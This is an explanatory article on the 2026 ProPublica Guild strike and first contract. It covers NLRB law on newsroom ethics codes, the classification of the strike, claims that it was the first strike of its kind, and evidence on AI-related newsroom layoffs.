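A ban on AI layoffs differs from a decision to buy software because it limits the employer's power to discharge people. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980) that union proposals to limit this power are ordinarily mandatory subjects of bargaining. Management therefore had to discuss the ban but did not have to agree to it.

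### Why newsroom ethics rules are different

The law on newspaper ethics codes began with an NLRB decision on 6 April 1976 about The Capital Times, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin. The board held that a newspaper could write a code of ethics without bargaining but had to bargain over the penalties for breaking it.

A dispute at the Pottstown Mercury, a newspaper in suburban Philadelphia, soon caused problems for that compromise. In April 1974 its publisher posted a code of ethics and sent every employee a copy with their pay. He mentioned Watergate, said that integrity was deteriorating around the country, and said it was time for the newspaper to set itself some goals. The code barred employees from accepting anything of value and told them to avoid second jobs, political involvement and community service that might compromise the paper's integrity. When the union asked to bargain, the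 publisher replied that the code was management's prerogative. The NLRB followed its Capital Times decision and ordered him to bargain only over the penalties.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both the newspaper's claim that the First Amendment gave it an absolute right to impose the rules and the union's claim that everything affecting working conditions was open to bargaining. Editorial integrity, the court wrote, is to a newspaper "what machinery is to a manufacturer", so a publisher must be free to make reasonable rules to protect it. But the board had to examine the rules one by one. A ban on gifts meant to influence coverage was easier to justify than a ban on free baseball tickets. The court also refused to separate penalties from rules. It agreed with a dissenting board member who had asked how anyone could bargain over a punishment for "violations" without discussing what the violations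 were.

The NLRB set out the current test in *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987), when the case came back to it. Under that test, penalties, whether express or implied, turn a statement of aspiration into a working condition, and the law presumes that the employer must bargain over it. A newspaper can overcome that presumption if the rule protects the core purposes of the enterprise, which include its editorial integrity. The rule must also be narrow, clear and limited to the employees it needs to cover. The newspaper can then adopt both the rule and its penalties without bargaining first.

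The board ordered the Mercury to withdraw its whole code, nearly 13 years after the publisher had posted it, though it left him free to write a narrower one. The code applied to all employees, including maintenance and circulation staff, and it bypassed the union by requiring anyone who did not fully subscribe to it to come forward and explain why. Some provisions also seemed to conflict. The code demanded prompt correction of errors but declared that there was "no excuse for inaccuracies", so an employee who admitted a mistake might be dismissed.

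### How the tests might apply to ProPublica

No ruling on the ProPublica charge has come to light, so what follows is an analysis of how the board might have reasoned.

ProPublica would probably first argue that a web page for readers is not a work rule. The page mentions no penalties, and much of it describes what ProPublica believes. But implied penalties also count under the test, and a reporter who pasted a confidential document into a public chatbot could reasonably expect to get into trouble. Once the AI lines were added to the Code of Ethics, which carries a threat of dismissal, this argument would no longer work, and ProPublica would have needed the exception for rules that protect editorial integrity.

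**Verification** is the easiest of the five for management to defend, because accuracy is central to an investigative newsroom and the rule is clear. *Katz* applies only to changes, and the rule may not have changed anything, since ProPublica's reporters already had to check what they published.

**Accountability** is harder. Requiring a person to review AI-assisted work is ordinary editorial control, but the principle also makes journalists responsible for errors from a tool their managers may have chosen, and reviewing its output takes time. Discipline and workload are standard subjects of bargaining. The union probably had its best case here, and its proposed right to refuse an unreliable tool dealt with the same problem. Management could cite Judge George MacKinnon's separate opinion in the Pottstown case. He thought a newspaper needed complete authority over standards of workmanship,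 though he also thought an excessive penalty might make a rule bargainable.

A disclosure rule would protect readers' trust and require little of staff, so ProPublica could probably adopt one without bargaining. Its weak point is the vague word "meaningful". In the Pottstown case, the NLRB accepted vague language in a newspaper's goals but not in rules that could get someone fired. ProPublica could have addressed this by giving examples of what staff had to disclose.

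The part of the integrity principle about misleading images resembles any serious newsroom's ban on fabrication and should pass easily. The promise that AI will not replace journalists' reporting and judgment is more awkward, because the two sides were bargaining over replacement at the time. The union could compare it to the raises in *Katz* that were better than anything the company had offered, since management was promising readers something it would not guarantee to staff. The comparison is strained because those raises increased employees' pay, while this promise gave employees nothing they could enforce.

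**Privacy and security** serve an obvious core purpose, because a newsroom that exposes its sources will soon lose them. The website version is also fairly specific about secure systems and public tools. The Code of Ethics version is much broader. It requires staff to "be sure" that their use of AI does not compromise sources, subjects or data, and nobody can be sure of that with software they didn't build. If managers enforced the rule by tracking which tools people used, they might also have to bargain over the tracking, since the NLRB has treated hidden workplace cameras as a mandatory subject of bargaining.

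ProPublica's code avoids some of the Mercury's other mistakes. Its lines on AI concern newsroom use, and it has some separate guidelines for business staff, although every employee must comply with the whole code. The yearly statement confirms only that an employee has read the code, and employees who disagree with it don't have to explain why to management.

ProPublica had a good defense for the substance of most of the principles, and the union had a reasonable complaint about discipline for breaking the vaguer ones. The omissions probably helped the union's case less than its public statements suggested. Leaving layoffs out of a policy doesn't change anything about layoffs, and management was already bargaining over them, as its offer of extra severance shows.

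Winning the charge would not have given the union the contract it wanted, because the board can order an employer to bargain but cannot make it accept a particular term. In the Pottstown case, the board made the newspaper withdraw its rules and negotiate over any new ones. The same order against ProPublica would have forced management to discuss its principles, but it would also have removed them, and the union agreed with them.

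### Why it matters what kind of strike it was

The charge's more immediate use was to protect the strikers. A photograph of the New York picket line in Muldowney's article shows signs that read "On ULP Strike", where ULP stands for unfair labor practice.

American law recognizes two main kinds of lawful strike. In an economic strike, employees stop work to get better terms, such as higher pay. The employer can't fire them for striking, but it can hire permanent replacements and keep them when the strike ends, so replaced strikers must wait for an opening. In an unfair labor practice strike, employees stop work at least partly because the employer has broken labor law. The employer can hire only temporary replacements, and strikers who offer unconditionally to return are entitled to their jobs back, even if the employer has to let the replacements go.

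If ProPublica had hired permanent replacements, the strikers would have had this protection only if ProPublica had committed an unfair labor practice and that was one of the reasons for the strike. Putting those words on a sign would not have been enough. The strikers could also have been asking for higher pay. But if the NLRB had rejected the charge, and no other violation was behind the strike, they would have been economic strikers from the start. Employees therefore take a risk if they rely on the label before there is a ruling.

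ProPublica could also have argued that staff would have struck even without the alleged failure to bargain. They voted in March to authorize a strike if they did not get a contract, according to Sato, and the union filed its charge only two days before they walked out. The union could point to its announcement on the day of the strike, in which The NewsGuild linked the stoppage to the charge and accused ProPublica of failing to bargain first "as required by labor law".

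Protection against permanent replacement was mostly a precaution for a 24-hour strike, since no employer could hire and train permanent replacements for 150 people in a day, least of all for investigative reporters. But CJR reported that members had authorized five days of striking and had four left, and the protection would have mattered more the longer they stayed out.

### What happened to the charge

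After a union files a charge, a regional office of the NLRB investigates. If the office finds merit and the parties don't settle, the agency issues a formal complaint, which goes to a judge and then possibly to the board and the courts. As of 9 July 2026, the NLRB docket listed the AI charge as open and had no entries other than the charge itself. No later record of its status has been found.

The union may since have withdrawn the charge. On 11 August, the NLRB approved the withdrawal of the union's unrelated 2023 charge. Unions often drop charges when they settle a contract, and the new contract left less to dispute because it requires ProPublica to keep an AI policy. Withdrawing a charge before a hearing requires the regional director's consent, according to the federal rule reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides.

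The union also had reasons not to count on a ruling. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found in 2026 that the NLRB under the Trump administration had become far more likely to dismiss new charges against employers. The agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, said it was protecting workers' rights by resolving cases more promptly. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reported that she issued a memorandum in August targeting precedents from the Biden years, and that the Republican-led board had regained the quorum it needs to decide cases. *Wendt* dates from the Biden years, so a long case over the AI policy might have ended with a weaker rule against unilateral changes.

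## What happened in the strike, and was it the first of its kind?

The ProPublica Guild went on strike for one day after preparing publicly for two months. AI was one of several causes, though much of the press described it as a strike over AI. Several outlets also called it the first of its kind, which is true only by a fairly narrow definition.

### From practice pickets to a strike vote

In February 2026, members held what the union called practice pickets outside ProPublica's offices in New York, Washington, Chicago and Austin, Texas. About 140 of them stopped work for an hour on a Wednesday afternoon, apparently 11 February, according to *ProPublica Workers Demand Accountability* in Hell Gate, a New York City news site. In Washington, NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss joined "about half a dozen workers" on the street, as he wrote in The NewsGuild's *Newsletter*.

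Both the union and management can learn from a rehearsal how many people will take part in a real strike. The union also circulated a pledge, and more than 80% of members signed to say they were prepared to strike unless ProPublica agreed to a fair contract, according to NYC CLC's *Ready to Strike*, a statement from the city's federation of unions. Members expected to lose pay, so they set up a fund for colleagues who couldn't afford to miss a day's wages.

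The formal vote ended on a Thursday evening in March, apparently the 19th. The union reported that 99% of members took part and that 92% voted yes. In a unit of 150 people, that means about 137 votes in favor and a dozen against. The vote gave the bargaining committee the power to call a strike of up to five days without asking members again.

In the last days before the strike, the union campaigned mainly on AI. It filed its NLRB charge over the AI policy on Monday, 6 April. On Tuesday, Schleuss wrote to ProPublica urging it to accept contract language on AI. The Guild said the same day that managers were putting themselves on "the wrong side of history" by resisting such language, The Objective reported.

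### What happened on 8 April

The strike began on Wednesday and lasted 24 hours. In New York, members picketed outside ProPublica's Lower Manhattan headquarters from nine to five and held a rally at midday. They marched around Scabby the Rat, a giant inflatable rat that American unions bring to labor disputes. One sign read "Thoughts not bots", and the chants included "you can't replace us with AI", according to Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI*.

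Other members picketed in Washington, a few blocks from the White House, and in downtown Chicago. Jeremy Kohler, a reporter based in St. Louis, traveled to Chicago to join the picket.

Far fewer people picketed than went on strike. Nieman Lab counted about two dozen picketers in New York, while CJR and Hell Gate both reported "dozens". Scott saw about a dozen in Washington. If Chicago drew about as many as Washington, roughly 50 people were picketing at any one time, a third of the unit. ProPublica's staff live all over the country and could strike by staying home and not working, so the small pickets don't indicate weak support. The usual figure of 150 strikers seems to be the size of the whole unit, not a count of those who stopped work, but the turnout in February and the margin of the vote make it likely that nearly everyone took part.

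The union also asked readers to observe what organizers call a digital picket line by staying away for 24 hours from ProPublica's website, its social media accounts and its stories on other platforms. Poynter reported that some members withdrew as speakers from that day's ProPublica online panel, "How to Use Our News App of Disclosures from Political Appointees". A petition calling on ProPublica to accept the union's terms went up on the day of the strike and had about 4,200 signatures by the next morning.

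Journalists who covered the strike did not report any effect on ProPublica's publishing, traffic or donations. A small effect would have been hard to see. ProPublica's investigations can take months, so losing one day would barely change what it published. It also relies on donations, so it would lose little money from a day without readers. In its strike announcement, the union asked supporters not to click on ProPublica's work but did not ask them to stop donating.

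The union struck mainly to pressure management by showing that it could stop work and was willing to do so again. Susan DeCarava of the NewsGuild of New York told The Objective that the purpose was "sending a strong statement to management". The union did not rule out using its four remaining strike days.

### Was the strike about AI?

Several headlines gave the impression that the strike was almost entirely about AI. Hell Gate called it a "One-Day Strike Against AI", which was wrong even as shorthand, since the union wanted rules for AI and its members already used it. TheWrap's headline blamed the walkout on stalled AI talks, but its article also listed job security, seniority and wages. Scott's headline in The Washington Post was more careful, describing the strike as "partly" over AI.

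Union officials published the same three complaints about management at least three times, in almost the same words but in a different order each time. The NewsGuild listed job security first, AI second and wages third when it announced the strike vote in March, then moved AI to the top in its release for the day of the strike. *STRIKE ALERT! NewsGuild-CWA Members Walk Off the Job at ProPublica*, from CWA District 1, the regional branch of the parent union, listed AI last. Reporters writing on 8 April probably worked from the release that listed AI first, and a strike over AI was fresher news than a strike over pay.

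Comments on the day were just as mixed. Kohler spoke about "significant gaps in pay" between teams and regions, and about making sure that people, not AI, produced ProPublica's journalism. Billy Gallagher, a CWA official who spoke at the New York rally, complained about two years of stalling and the rejection of basic job protections. J. David McSwane, who covers civil rights, accepted that AI could be a useful reporting tool but wanted skilled people "behind the steering wheel". Kirsten Berg picketed even though she trusted that ProPublica wasn't trying to replace its reporters, so fear of losing a job to AI did not motivate every striker.

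Mark Olalde of the bargaining committee gave the most direct explanation, telling Poynter that the strike happened only because of the "absolutely wild length of time" of the talks and the intransigence of senior managers. That complaint covers the whole negotiation, but he also said that some of management's positions on AI and job protections, unlike its approach to pay, closely resembled those of for-profit chains. AI and job security were therefore probably bigger obstacles than pay, though AI and job security are hard to separate because a seniority rule would also apply to layoffs caused by AI.

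A later strike suggests that a union in this position might have walked out even if AI had not been in dispute. On 2 December 2026, staff at CQ Roll Call, which covers Congress, also struck for 24 hours after more than two years of talks on a first contract. In their letter to readers, reproduced in *Workers ask readers not to engage with CQ Roll Call* (Hakimi, 2026), they complained about pay, legal protections, severance and layoffs that the company made without bargaining first, but did not mention AI. The comparison is imperfect because CQ Roll Call's staff had lost colleagues to layoffs in the past year. ProPublica's staff had no layoffs to protest and were fairly well paid, so they may have needed another reason to strike, which could have been AI.

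The strike is best described as a dispute over a first contract, with AI among the main points of disagreement. No one can know whether members would still have struck if management had agreed to ban AI layoffs but refused everything else.

### Was it the first?

Nieman Lab made the most careful version of this claim in its April report, which called the strike the first time a major US newsroom had walked out partly to demand protection from AI-related layoffs. The qualifiers "major" and "partly" are both important, but headlines often omitted them. In March, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) had announced that ProPublica's union had authorized "the first U.S. newsroom strike over AI protections".

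The Objective went further and wrongly described it as the first work stoppage in the United States called in part over generative AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and its actors followed in July, and both wanted limits on AI. The writers didn't want studios to use it to undercut their pay and credit, and the actors wanted control over digital copies of themselves. Both strikes lasted months and involved many thousands of people.

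Muldowney wrote that ProPublica's staff were the first journalists to strike over AI provisions. That is also wrong, and one of the counterexamples comes from the same union local. On 6 April 2024, journalists at the Democrat and Chronicle, a daily newspaper in Rochester, New York, went on strike against its owner, the Gannett chain. The NewsGuild of New York represented the 24 strikers, according to The NewsGuild's *Total Eclipse of the News* (2024).

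Pay was their main issue, but they also wanted protection from the misuse of AI in producing news, the Rochester Business Journal (2024) reported. Justin Murphy, the vice chair of their union, wanted protection from AI so that "in two to three years, that's not coming to take our jobs", as quoted in WHEC's *The strike is on*.

The Rochester strikers arguably took a bigger risk than ProPublica's. They walked out two days before a total solar eclipse that their newsroom had worked hard to prepare for, and they planned to stay out until they had a contract, according to Poynter (2024). Gannett sent journalists from Alabama and South Carolina to write local eclipse stories.

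Rochester's journalists may have raised the issue even earlier. On 5 June 2023, hundreds of Gannett journalists at about two dozen newspapers walked out, mainly to demand an end to cost-cutting and a change of leadership, Fortune (2023) reported. *Journalists On Strike in This New York City*, an undated item from the local radio station WBUF that appears to describe the same strike, lists protection from the misuse of AI among the Rochester staff's demands. The evidence is thin, and AI was at most a local demand in a strike about other things.

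Nieman Lab's claim therefore depends on the word "major". The claim holds because a newsroom of 24 isn't major by most standards, but it concerns the employer's size and fame. AI also seems to have been more central at ProPublica, where it was one of the union's three main complaints, than in Rochester, where it came after pay and job protections.

CJR instead called the strike the first of its kind "authorized" at a major news organization. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, may be an earlier case. Its union authorized a strike vote on 29 April, apparently in 2024, partly to win job protection against AI, according to Digiday. That only means the union agreed to hold a vote, so CJR's claim would be wrong only if Dow Jones staff then voted to allow a strike.

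### The Italian strikes

Italian journalists had also struck with AI among their demands before ProPublica's staff did. The National Federation of the Italian Press (FNSI), the national journalists' union, called a strike for 28 November 2025. Its statement for the day, *Giornalisti in sciopero* (2025), asked for a new national contract that would, among other things, regulate the use of AI. The union called further strikes for 27 March and 16 April 2026, so ProPublica's walkout fell between the second and third.

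AI was a smaller part of the Italian dispute than of ProPublica's. The union's main complaint, in the statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore's *Fnsi trade union communiqué* (2026), was that the national contract had expired ten years earlier and that inflation had since cut the value of journalists' pay by about 20%. It also objected to early retirements, low rates for freelancers and unpaid use of articles by online platforms. Well down its list of complaints, the union accused publishers of refusing to accept basic rules on AI and said they were "evidently ready to replace journalists". The Reuters Institute gave that refusal as the reason the union had called two strike days.

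The publishers' federation argued in reply that restrictive rules on AI would soon be out of date and that companies should adopt ethical codes instead, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Contract*, which printed both sides' statements. ProPublica's managers also preferred published principles to contract terms, though unlike the publishers, they had no decade-old contract to defend.

An Italian strike could be much more visible to readers. On 16 April the financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore told readers in its *Fnsi union communiqué on the press strike of 16 April 2026* (2026) that it would not be on newsstands or update its website.

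### More newsroom strikes over AI

On the picket line in New York, DeCarava predicted "more and more concentrated conflicts" over who decides how newsrooms use AI. The next one came seven weeks later, on 26 May, when journalists at five McClatchy newspapers, four in Washington state and one in Idaho, struck for a day over alleged unfair labor practices. Their three main demands were higher wages, ethical limits on AI and time to report difficult stories.

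By then the two sides had made progress on AI but were still deadlocked on wages. *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (West, 2026) reports that Kristine Sherred, a food reporter at The Tacoma News Tribune, said McClatchy had resisted at first but that the two sides had since moved forward on "common sense" AI protections. Sherred also complained that McClatchy told the union it couldn't pay more and then spent money on AI.

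In November 2026, Reuters journalists authorized a strike over wages and AI protections. If their bargaining committee called one, it would be their first open-ended stoppage since 1980, according to *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026). Their last strike, in 2022, lasted 24 hours.

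## How likely was AI to cost newsroom jobs?

Few newsroom layoffs in 2025 and 2026 had a clear link to AI, and most had familiar causes such as falling revenue. But the risk was growing, and it was greater for routine writing and support work than for the long investigations that ProPublica specializes in. AI search tools could also cause job losses indirectly by drawing readers away from news sites.

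### What managers and union leaders reported

The broadest evidence comes from a survey in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, asked 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries and territories whether AI had reduced the number of jobs at their organizations. Of these, 67% said it had not, 16% said they had cut a handful of jobs, counting freelancers as well as staff, and 9% said they had added some.

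The institute chose these managers rather than drawing a random sample of newsrooms. Managers may also prefer not to admit to AI cuts. Each answer counts equally, whether the person runs a small website or a national chain, so one large company could cut many jobs and barely change the percentages.

The risk of future cuts depends partly on why the number was so low. Of the same managers, 42% described the results of their newsroom AI projects as limited, and only 13% called them transformational. If newsrooms kept their staff because the tools weren't good enough yet, cuts would probably increase as the tools improved. Better tools would pose less of a threat to jobs if newsrooms kept people because they wanted more reporting from them. Each reason probably applies to some newsrooms.

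Union leaders gave a similar account, though they had more reason than managers to publicize such losses. In April 2026 the Reuters Institute interviewed four union representatives from the United States, Greece and the Philippines, and none knew of a member whom AI had replaced. Four interviews are not much evidence, and the institute thought the situation "might be starting to change".

### Fortune: an employer that named AI

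The business magazine Fortune cut about 10% of its staff in July 2025, or about 36 people based on an outside estimate of 360 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Anastasia Nyrkovskaya, blamed falling web traffic and the "onset of AI", according to TheWrap's *Fortune Cuts 10% of Staff*.

"Onset of AI" could mean that software now did the work of the people who left, or that readers were getting answers from AI search tools instead of visiting the site. The second reading fits better with the complaint about traffic. Roush (2025) reported in *Fortune is making more layoffs* that insiders insisted the cuts had nothing to do with Fortune's trial of AI-written news.

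That denial may be narrower than it sounds. Roush also reported that the editor in chief was expected to describe a move away from "commodity reporting", meaning routine news that many outlets carry, and toward in-depth coverage. Weeks earlier, Fortune had told staff that it would publish more stories co-written with chatbots, partly to deliver breaking news faster, according to Semafor. So Fortune was moving its journalists off routine news at about the time it was giving more of that news to software. The two decisions complement each other, though the magazine might have made the same cuts without the software.

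AI-assisted writing then became a sizable part of Fortune's output. Nick Lichtenberg, the editor who led the work, uploaded a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, had it write an article, and then edited and published the result. He produced more stories in six months than any colleague did in a year, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted by Roush (2026) in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*. A newsroom with an editor that productive could decide not to hire another writer, and that lost job would not be counted as a layoff.

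If AI search was what hurt Fortune, a clause like the one ProPublica's union wanted would not have helped, because it covered only layoffs caused by the employer's own adoption of AI. Google search sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% less to American ones, according to data in the Reuters Institute's survey report. It is unclear how much of that drop came from the AI summaries above Google's search results. The summaries mostly did not appear for hard news, and publishers of lifestyle and practical information were more likely to lose readers to them.

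### The Associated Press

On 6 April 2026, two days before the ProPublica strike, the Associated Press (AP) offered buyouts (payments for agreeing to leave) to more than 120 of its US journalists, by their union's count. About 40 people accepted, and the AP laid off another 20 in May, Newsday reported. The agency wanted to cut its global staff by less than 5%. *AP says it will offer buyouts* (Bauder, 2026) quotes an undated estimate of 3,700 employees. If that estimate is right, the cut would be fewer than 185 people.

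The AP's finances explain these cuts better than AI does, though some coverage linked them to AI. Bauder and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* that the AP's revenue from newspapers had fallen by 25% in four years, and that big newspaper companies now supplied only 10% of its income. Its revenue from technology companies had grown by 200% over the same period. OpenAI had licensed part of the AP's text archive, and Google paid for news to use in its Gemini chatbot. AI was therefore a source of income for the AP, at least in the short term.

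The union complained that the AP had ignored a request to bargain over AI and was choosing to "flirt with artificial intelligence" instead of training its staff. But the May layoffs hit photographers and investigative, business and sports journalists across 12 states, according to TheWrap's *AP News Lays Off 20 US-Based Journalists in Pivot Away From Print*, and software could not easily have taken over most of those jobs.

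The union had better evidence for its complaint about outsourcing. The AP moved 19 video producer jobs from the United States to India over the summer, according to the union's account in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026). *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* (Katz, 2026) reports that in November the AP planned to cut eight American photo editing jobs and send that work to India too. Editing and production are also among the tasks that AI does best. An employer that had promised not to replace those workers with software could still replace them with cheaper workers abroad.

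### McClatchy

The newspaper chain McClatchy, whose staff in Washington state and Idaho had struck in May, laid off more than 90 unionized employees at 17 publications on 10 September 2026. They made up about 40% of its NewsGuild members, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), though a day later Noveck cited a union figure of about 30%. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

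Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, told staff that McClatchy could not keep investing "where subscriber interest does not support the investment". An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI. The jobs McClatchy cut partly support that claim. The company laid off city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma and the only two investigative reporters at The Charlotte Observer. Its main AI tool mostly summarized articles staff had already written, so it could not replace the reporters who went to meetings. But The Miami Herald also lost its only video producer and its whole audience team, and the tool could do some of their work, since it wrote video scripts and versions of stories for different audiences.

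McClatchy also told the union in Idaho that the cuts were not due to an inability to pay wages, according to a document that Mills Rodrigo obtained. This may not mean that the company could afford its reporters and preferred to spend the money on AI. An American employer that claims in bargaining that it can't afford to pay can be required to open its books to the union, so companies have a reason to avoid saying so.

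Two months later, executives were much more open about money and AI. At a staff meeting on 6 November, they said paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%, according to a recording described in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). They presented a plan to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in daily work across the company. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said the plan would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and provide cash "to keep the business afloat".

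McClatchy most likely decided that local reporting no longer paid for itself and saw AI as a cheaper way to fill its websites. If so, AI influenced the company's choice of business more than it replaced particular reporters. People still lost their jobs, but they would have a harder time proving that AI was the cause.

### Fewer tasks, same staff

Cleveland's Plain Dealer changed its reporters' jobs without announcing any layoffs. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired an "AI rewrite specialist". Reporters send their typed notes and quotes to the specialist, who uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The specialist checks the draft, and the reporter reviews it before publication. The newspaper uses the system mainly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties.

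Quinn said he did not want to reduce the staff or publish more, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). One of his editors said that reporters were writing as many stories as before and had gained an extra day each week for reporting. Yet Quinn also said that reporters in those counties were now expected to file four stories a day, according to Oremus and Nover's *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026). Such a heavy quota would leave less time for visiting people than the first account implies.

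AI may well have protected jobs in Cleveland. The newsroom shrank from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, mostly before generative AI existed. Quinn said the technology was improving the newspaper's finances and helping it keep staff. The newspaper has also used AI to restore some coverage of suburbs where it had closed its bureaus. If those suburbs would otherwise have had no coverage, using AI there did not replace anyone's work.

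Some of his staff were unconvinced. One worried about the transcription, proofreading and copy editing that Quinn wanted AI to do, and said that this "busy work" had been "someone else's job". Another feared that young journalists would miss valuable training. A third was surprised to be criticized in a performance review for using AI too little. One applicant had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. So even if nobody leaves, the newspaper may need fewer people in support roles and offer beginners less practice at writing.

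### Why it is hard to say what caused a layoff

AI spread through newsrooms while many of them were losing money, so the effects of AI and financial losses on jobs are hard to separate. People outside a company usually can't tell whether it would have cut the same job without AI, and its managers may not know either. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, also made cuts in September 2026, and its spokesperson mentioned "evolving audience behaviors, changing market dynamics and advances in technology." She gave no numbers and did not say how much each factor had mattered.

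A ban on AI layoffs would not cover buyouts or unfilled posts, which can make up most of a newsroom's job cuts. In May 2026, NPR, the public radio network, laid off 10 journalists, bought out at least 18 and planned to leave eight vacancies unfilled, according to *NPR's newsroom shrinks through buyouts and layoffs* (Folkenflik, 2026). NPR was trying to save money and reorganize, and there is no sign that AI was the reason. Layoffs accounted for only 10 of the 36 or more positions cut at NPR, and 20 of about 60 at the AP.

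Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. A company with falling sales can blame AI to present job cuts as modernization. In January 2026, Fortune's *Layoffs* section ran a headline, citing the research firm Oxford Economics, that AI layoffs looked increasingly like "corporate fiction". A news publisher may have stronger reasons to understate AI's role, because many readers dislike AI-written news and a union can file a grievance if its contract restricts AI layoffs. Under the contract at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a reporter there, pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* that the word "directly" leaves the company a lot of room.

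A newsroom's coverage after a layoff may be better evidence of whether AI replaced a reporter than what managers say at the time. If software is producing the same kind of stories six months later, there is a fairly strong case that it replaced the reporter. The employer probably just stopped paying for the coverage if nobody writes about the subject any more. But this evidence arrives late, when the reporter may already have found another job.

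### The risk at ProPublica

ProPublica was safer than any of these companies. It depends on donations, so a fall in search traffic would not reduce its income as directly as it would for a newspaper that sells advertising and subscriptions. Its staff had grown for years, and a growing organization can more easily find other work for people whose existing work shrinks.

ProPublica's main product, investigative reporting, was also harder to automate. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, said that AI had proved useful for gathering and analyzing data in investigations, but that its value for writing in-depth stories was unproven. Publishers in the Reuters Institute's survey expected such work to become more valuable. The share planning more original investigations and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share planning less by 91 percentage points,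 while for general news the share planning less was larger by 38 points.

But the union also represented copy editors, developers and business staff, whose work was more exposed to AI, so reporters' jobs are a poor guide to the risk for the whole unit. In the same survey, 64% of managers rated AI as very important for back-end tasks such as transcription, copy editing help and labeling content. For coding and product development the figure was 44%, up 16 points in a year, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then. McClatchy was using AI in finance and legal review by November 2026. ProPublica would not necessarily have dismissed such employees, since a developer who can build a database in half the time might build two.

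AI was very unlikely to replace ProPublica's reporters en masse during a four-year contract. It could plausibly have eliminated a few support jobs, most likely through posts left empty when people quit. Layoffs would become more likely if donations fell sharply just as software became able to do more of the work.

ProPublica has never had layoffs, which is reassuring, but McClatchy shows how quickly a policy can change. When Farmer explained to staff in September why the chain had just laid off so many local reporters, he said it had made "a deliberate choice" for five years to maintain its investment in them.

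## What did the July 2026 contract settle?

The ProPublica Guild's first contract gave its members raises, protection from arbitrary dismissal and a role in discussions about AI. It probably did not give them a ban on AI layoffs, their best-known demand.

### The vote

Members ratified the contract on Friday, 31 July 2026, 114 days after the strike and about 31 months after talks began. In an announcement dated 31 July on its website, The NewsGuild said they had voted "on Friday". That fits a 6 August report by the parent union, CWA (2026), which placed the vote in the previous week.

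The NewsGuild and CWA both called the vote overwhelming, but neither gave a count. Members evidently preferred this deal to more bargaining and perhaps more strikes, though they may not have gotten everything they wanted.

Neither the full contract nor any statement from ProPublica about it has been found. The known terms come from a list of "highlights" in the union's announcement, and a union has good reason to list its gains and omit its concessions.

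### Pay

Raises range from 13% to 24% over the four years. If spread evenly, that is about 3.1% to 5.5% a year, compounded.

The union had wanted raises that kept up with the cost of living. The contract's smallest raises, 13% over four years, will do so only if inflation averages 3.1% a year or less. At 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, prices would rise by 8.2% over the four years, and employees with the smallest raises would gain about 4.4% in buying power. At 4%, prices would rise by 17%, and those employees would lose about 3.4%. Employees with a 24% raise would gain buying power at either rate.

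Members' total earnings also depend on when the raises take effect. Someone on $100,000 would earn $452,000 over four years if the whole 13% came at the start, but about $432,000 if it came in four equal yearly raises, beginning at once. The NewsGuild did not publish the schedule or mention back pay, so it is unclear whether members made up for price rises during the long talks. That depends partly on what raises ProPublica gave them in the meantime.

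The contract also sets minimum salaries, the lowest of which is $75,000. That is 9% more than the $68,500 minimum at Forbes, where members of the same union local ratified a three-year contract a month later, according to The NewsGuild. ProPublica's unit includes business staff as well as journalists. The union didn't report how many members earned less than the new minimums and would therefore get a raise.

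About 15% of members, or roughly 22 of the 150 people in the unit, will receive individual raises. They include local reporters and business-side employees, the two groups whose low pay the union had complained about. The NewsGuild described these raises as "helping to remedy" old disparities, which suggests some gaps remain.

### Job security and working conditions

The contract has a just cause clause, which The NewsGuild says guarantees due process and representation to anyone facing discipline or dismissal. Management had already proposed its own version of just cause before the strike, so agreeing to the clause was a smaller step than it may sound. Without the earlier drafts, it is hard to tell how much the union improved the wording.

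The union's list does not include a seniority rule. Layoffs at the Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom that has worked with ProPublica, show why one might matter. Like ProPublica, the Tribune had never had layoffs. Then in 2023 it laid off 10% of its staff, including some of the most tenured, according to The NewsGuild. Its employees launched a union the following January.

ProPublica's staff did get a 14-month recall list, which the union calls one of the longest in the industry. The list would help a copy editor if ProPublica replaced her with software, found the results poor and decided within 14 months to hire a copy editor again. If the software worked well, there might be no such opening, and she would have to hope for another job she was qualified for.

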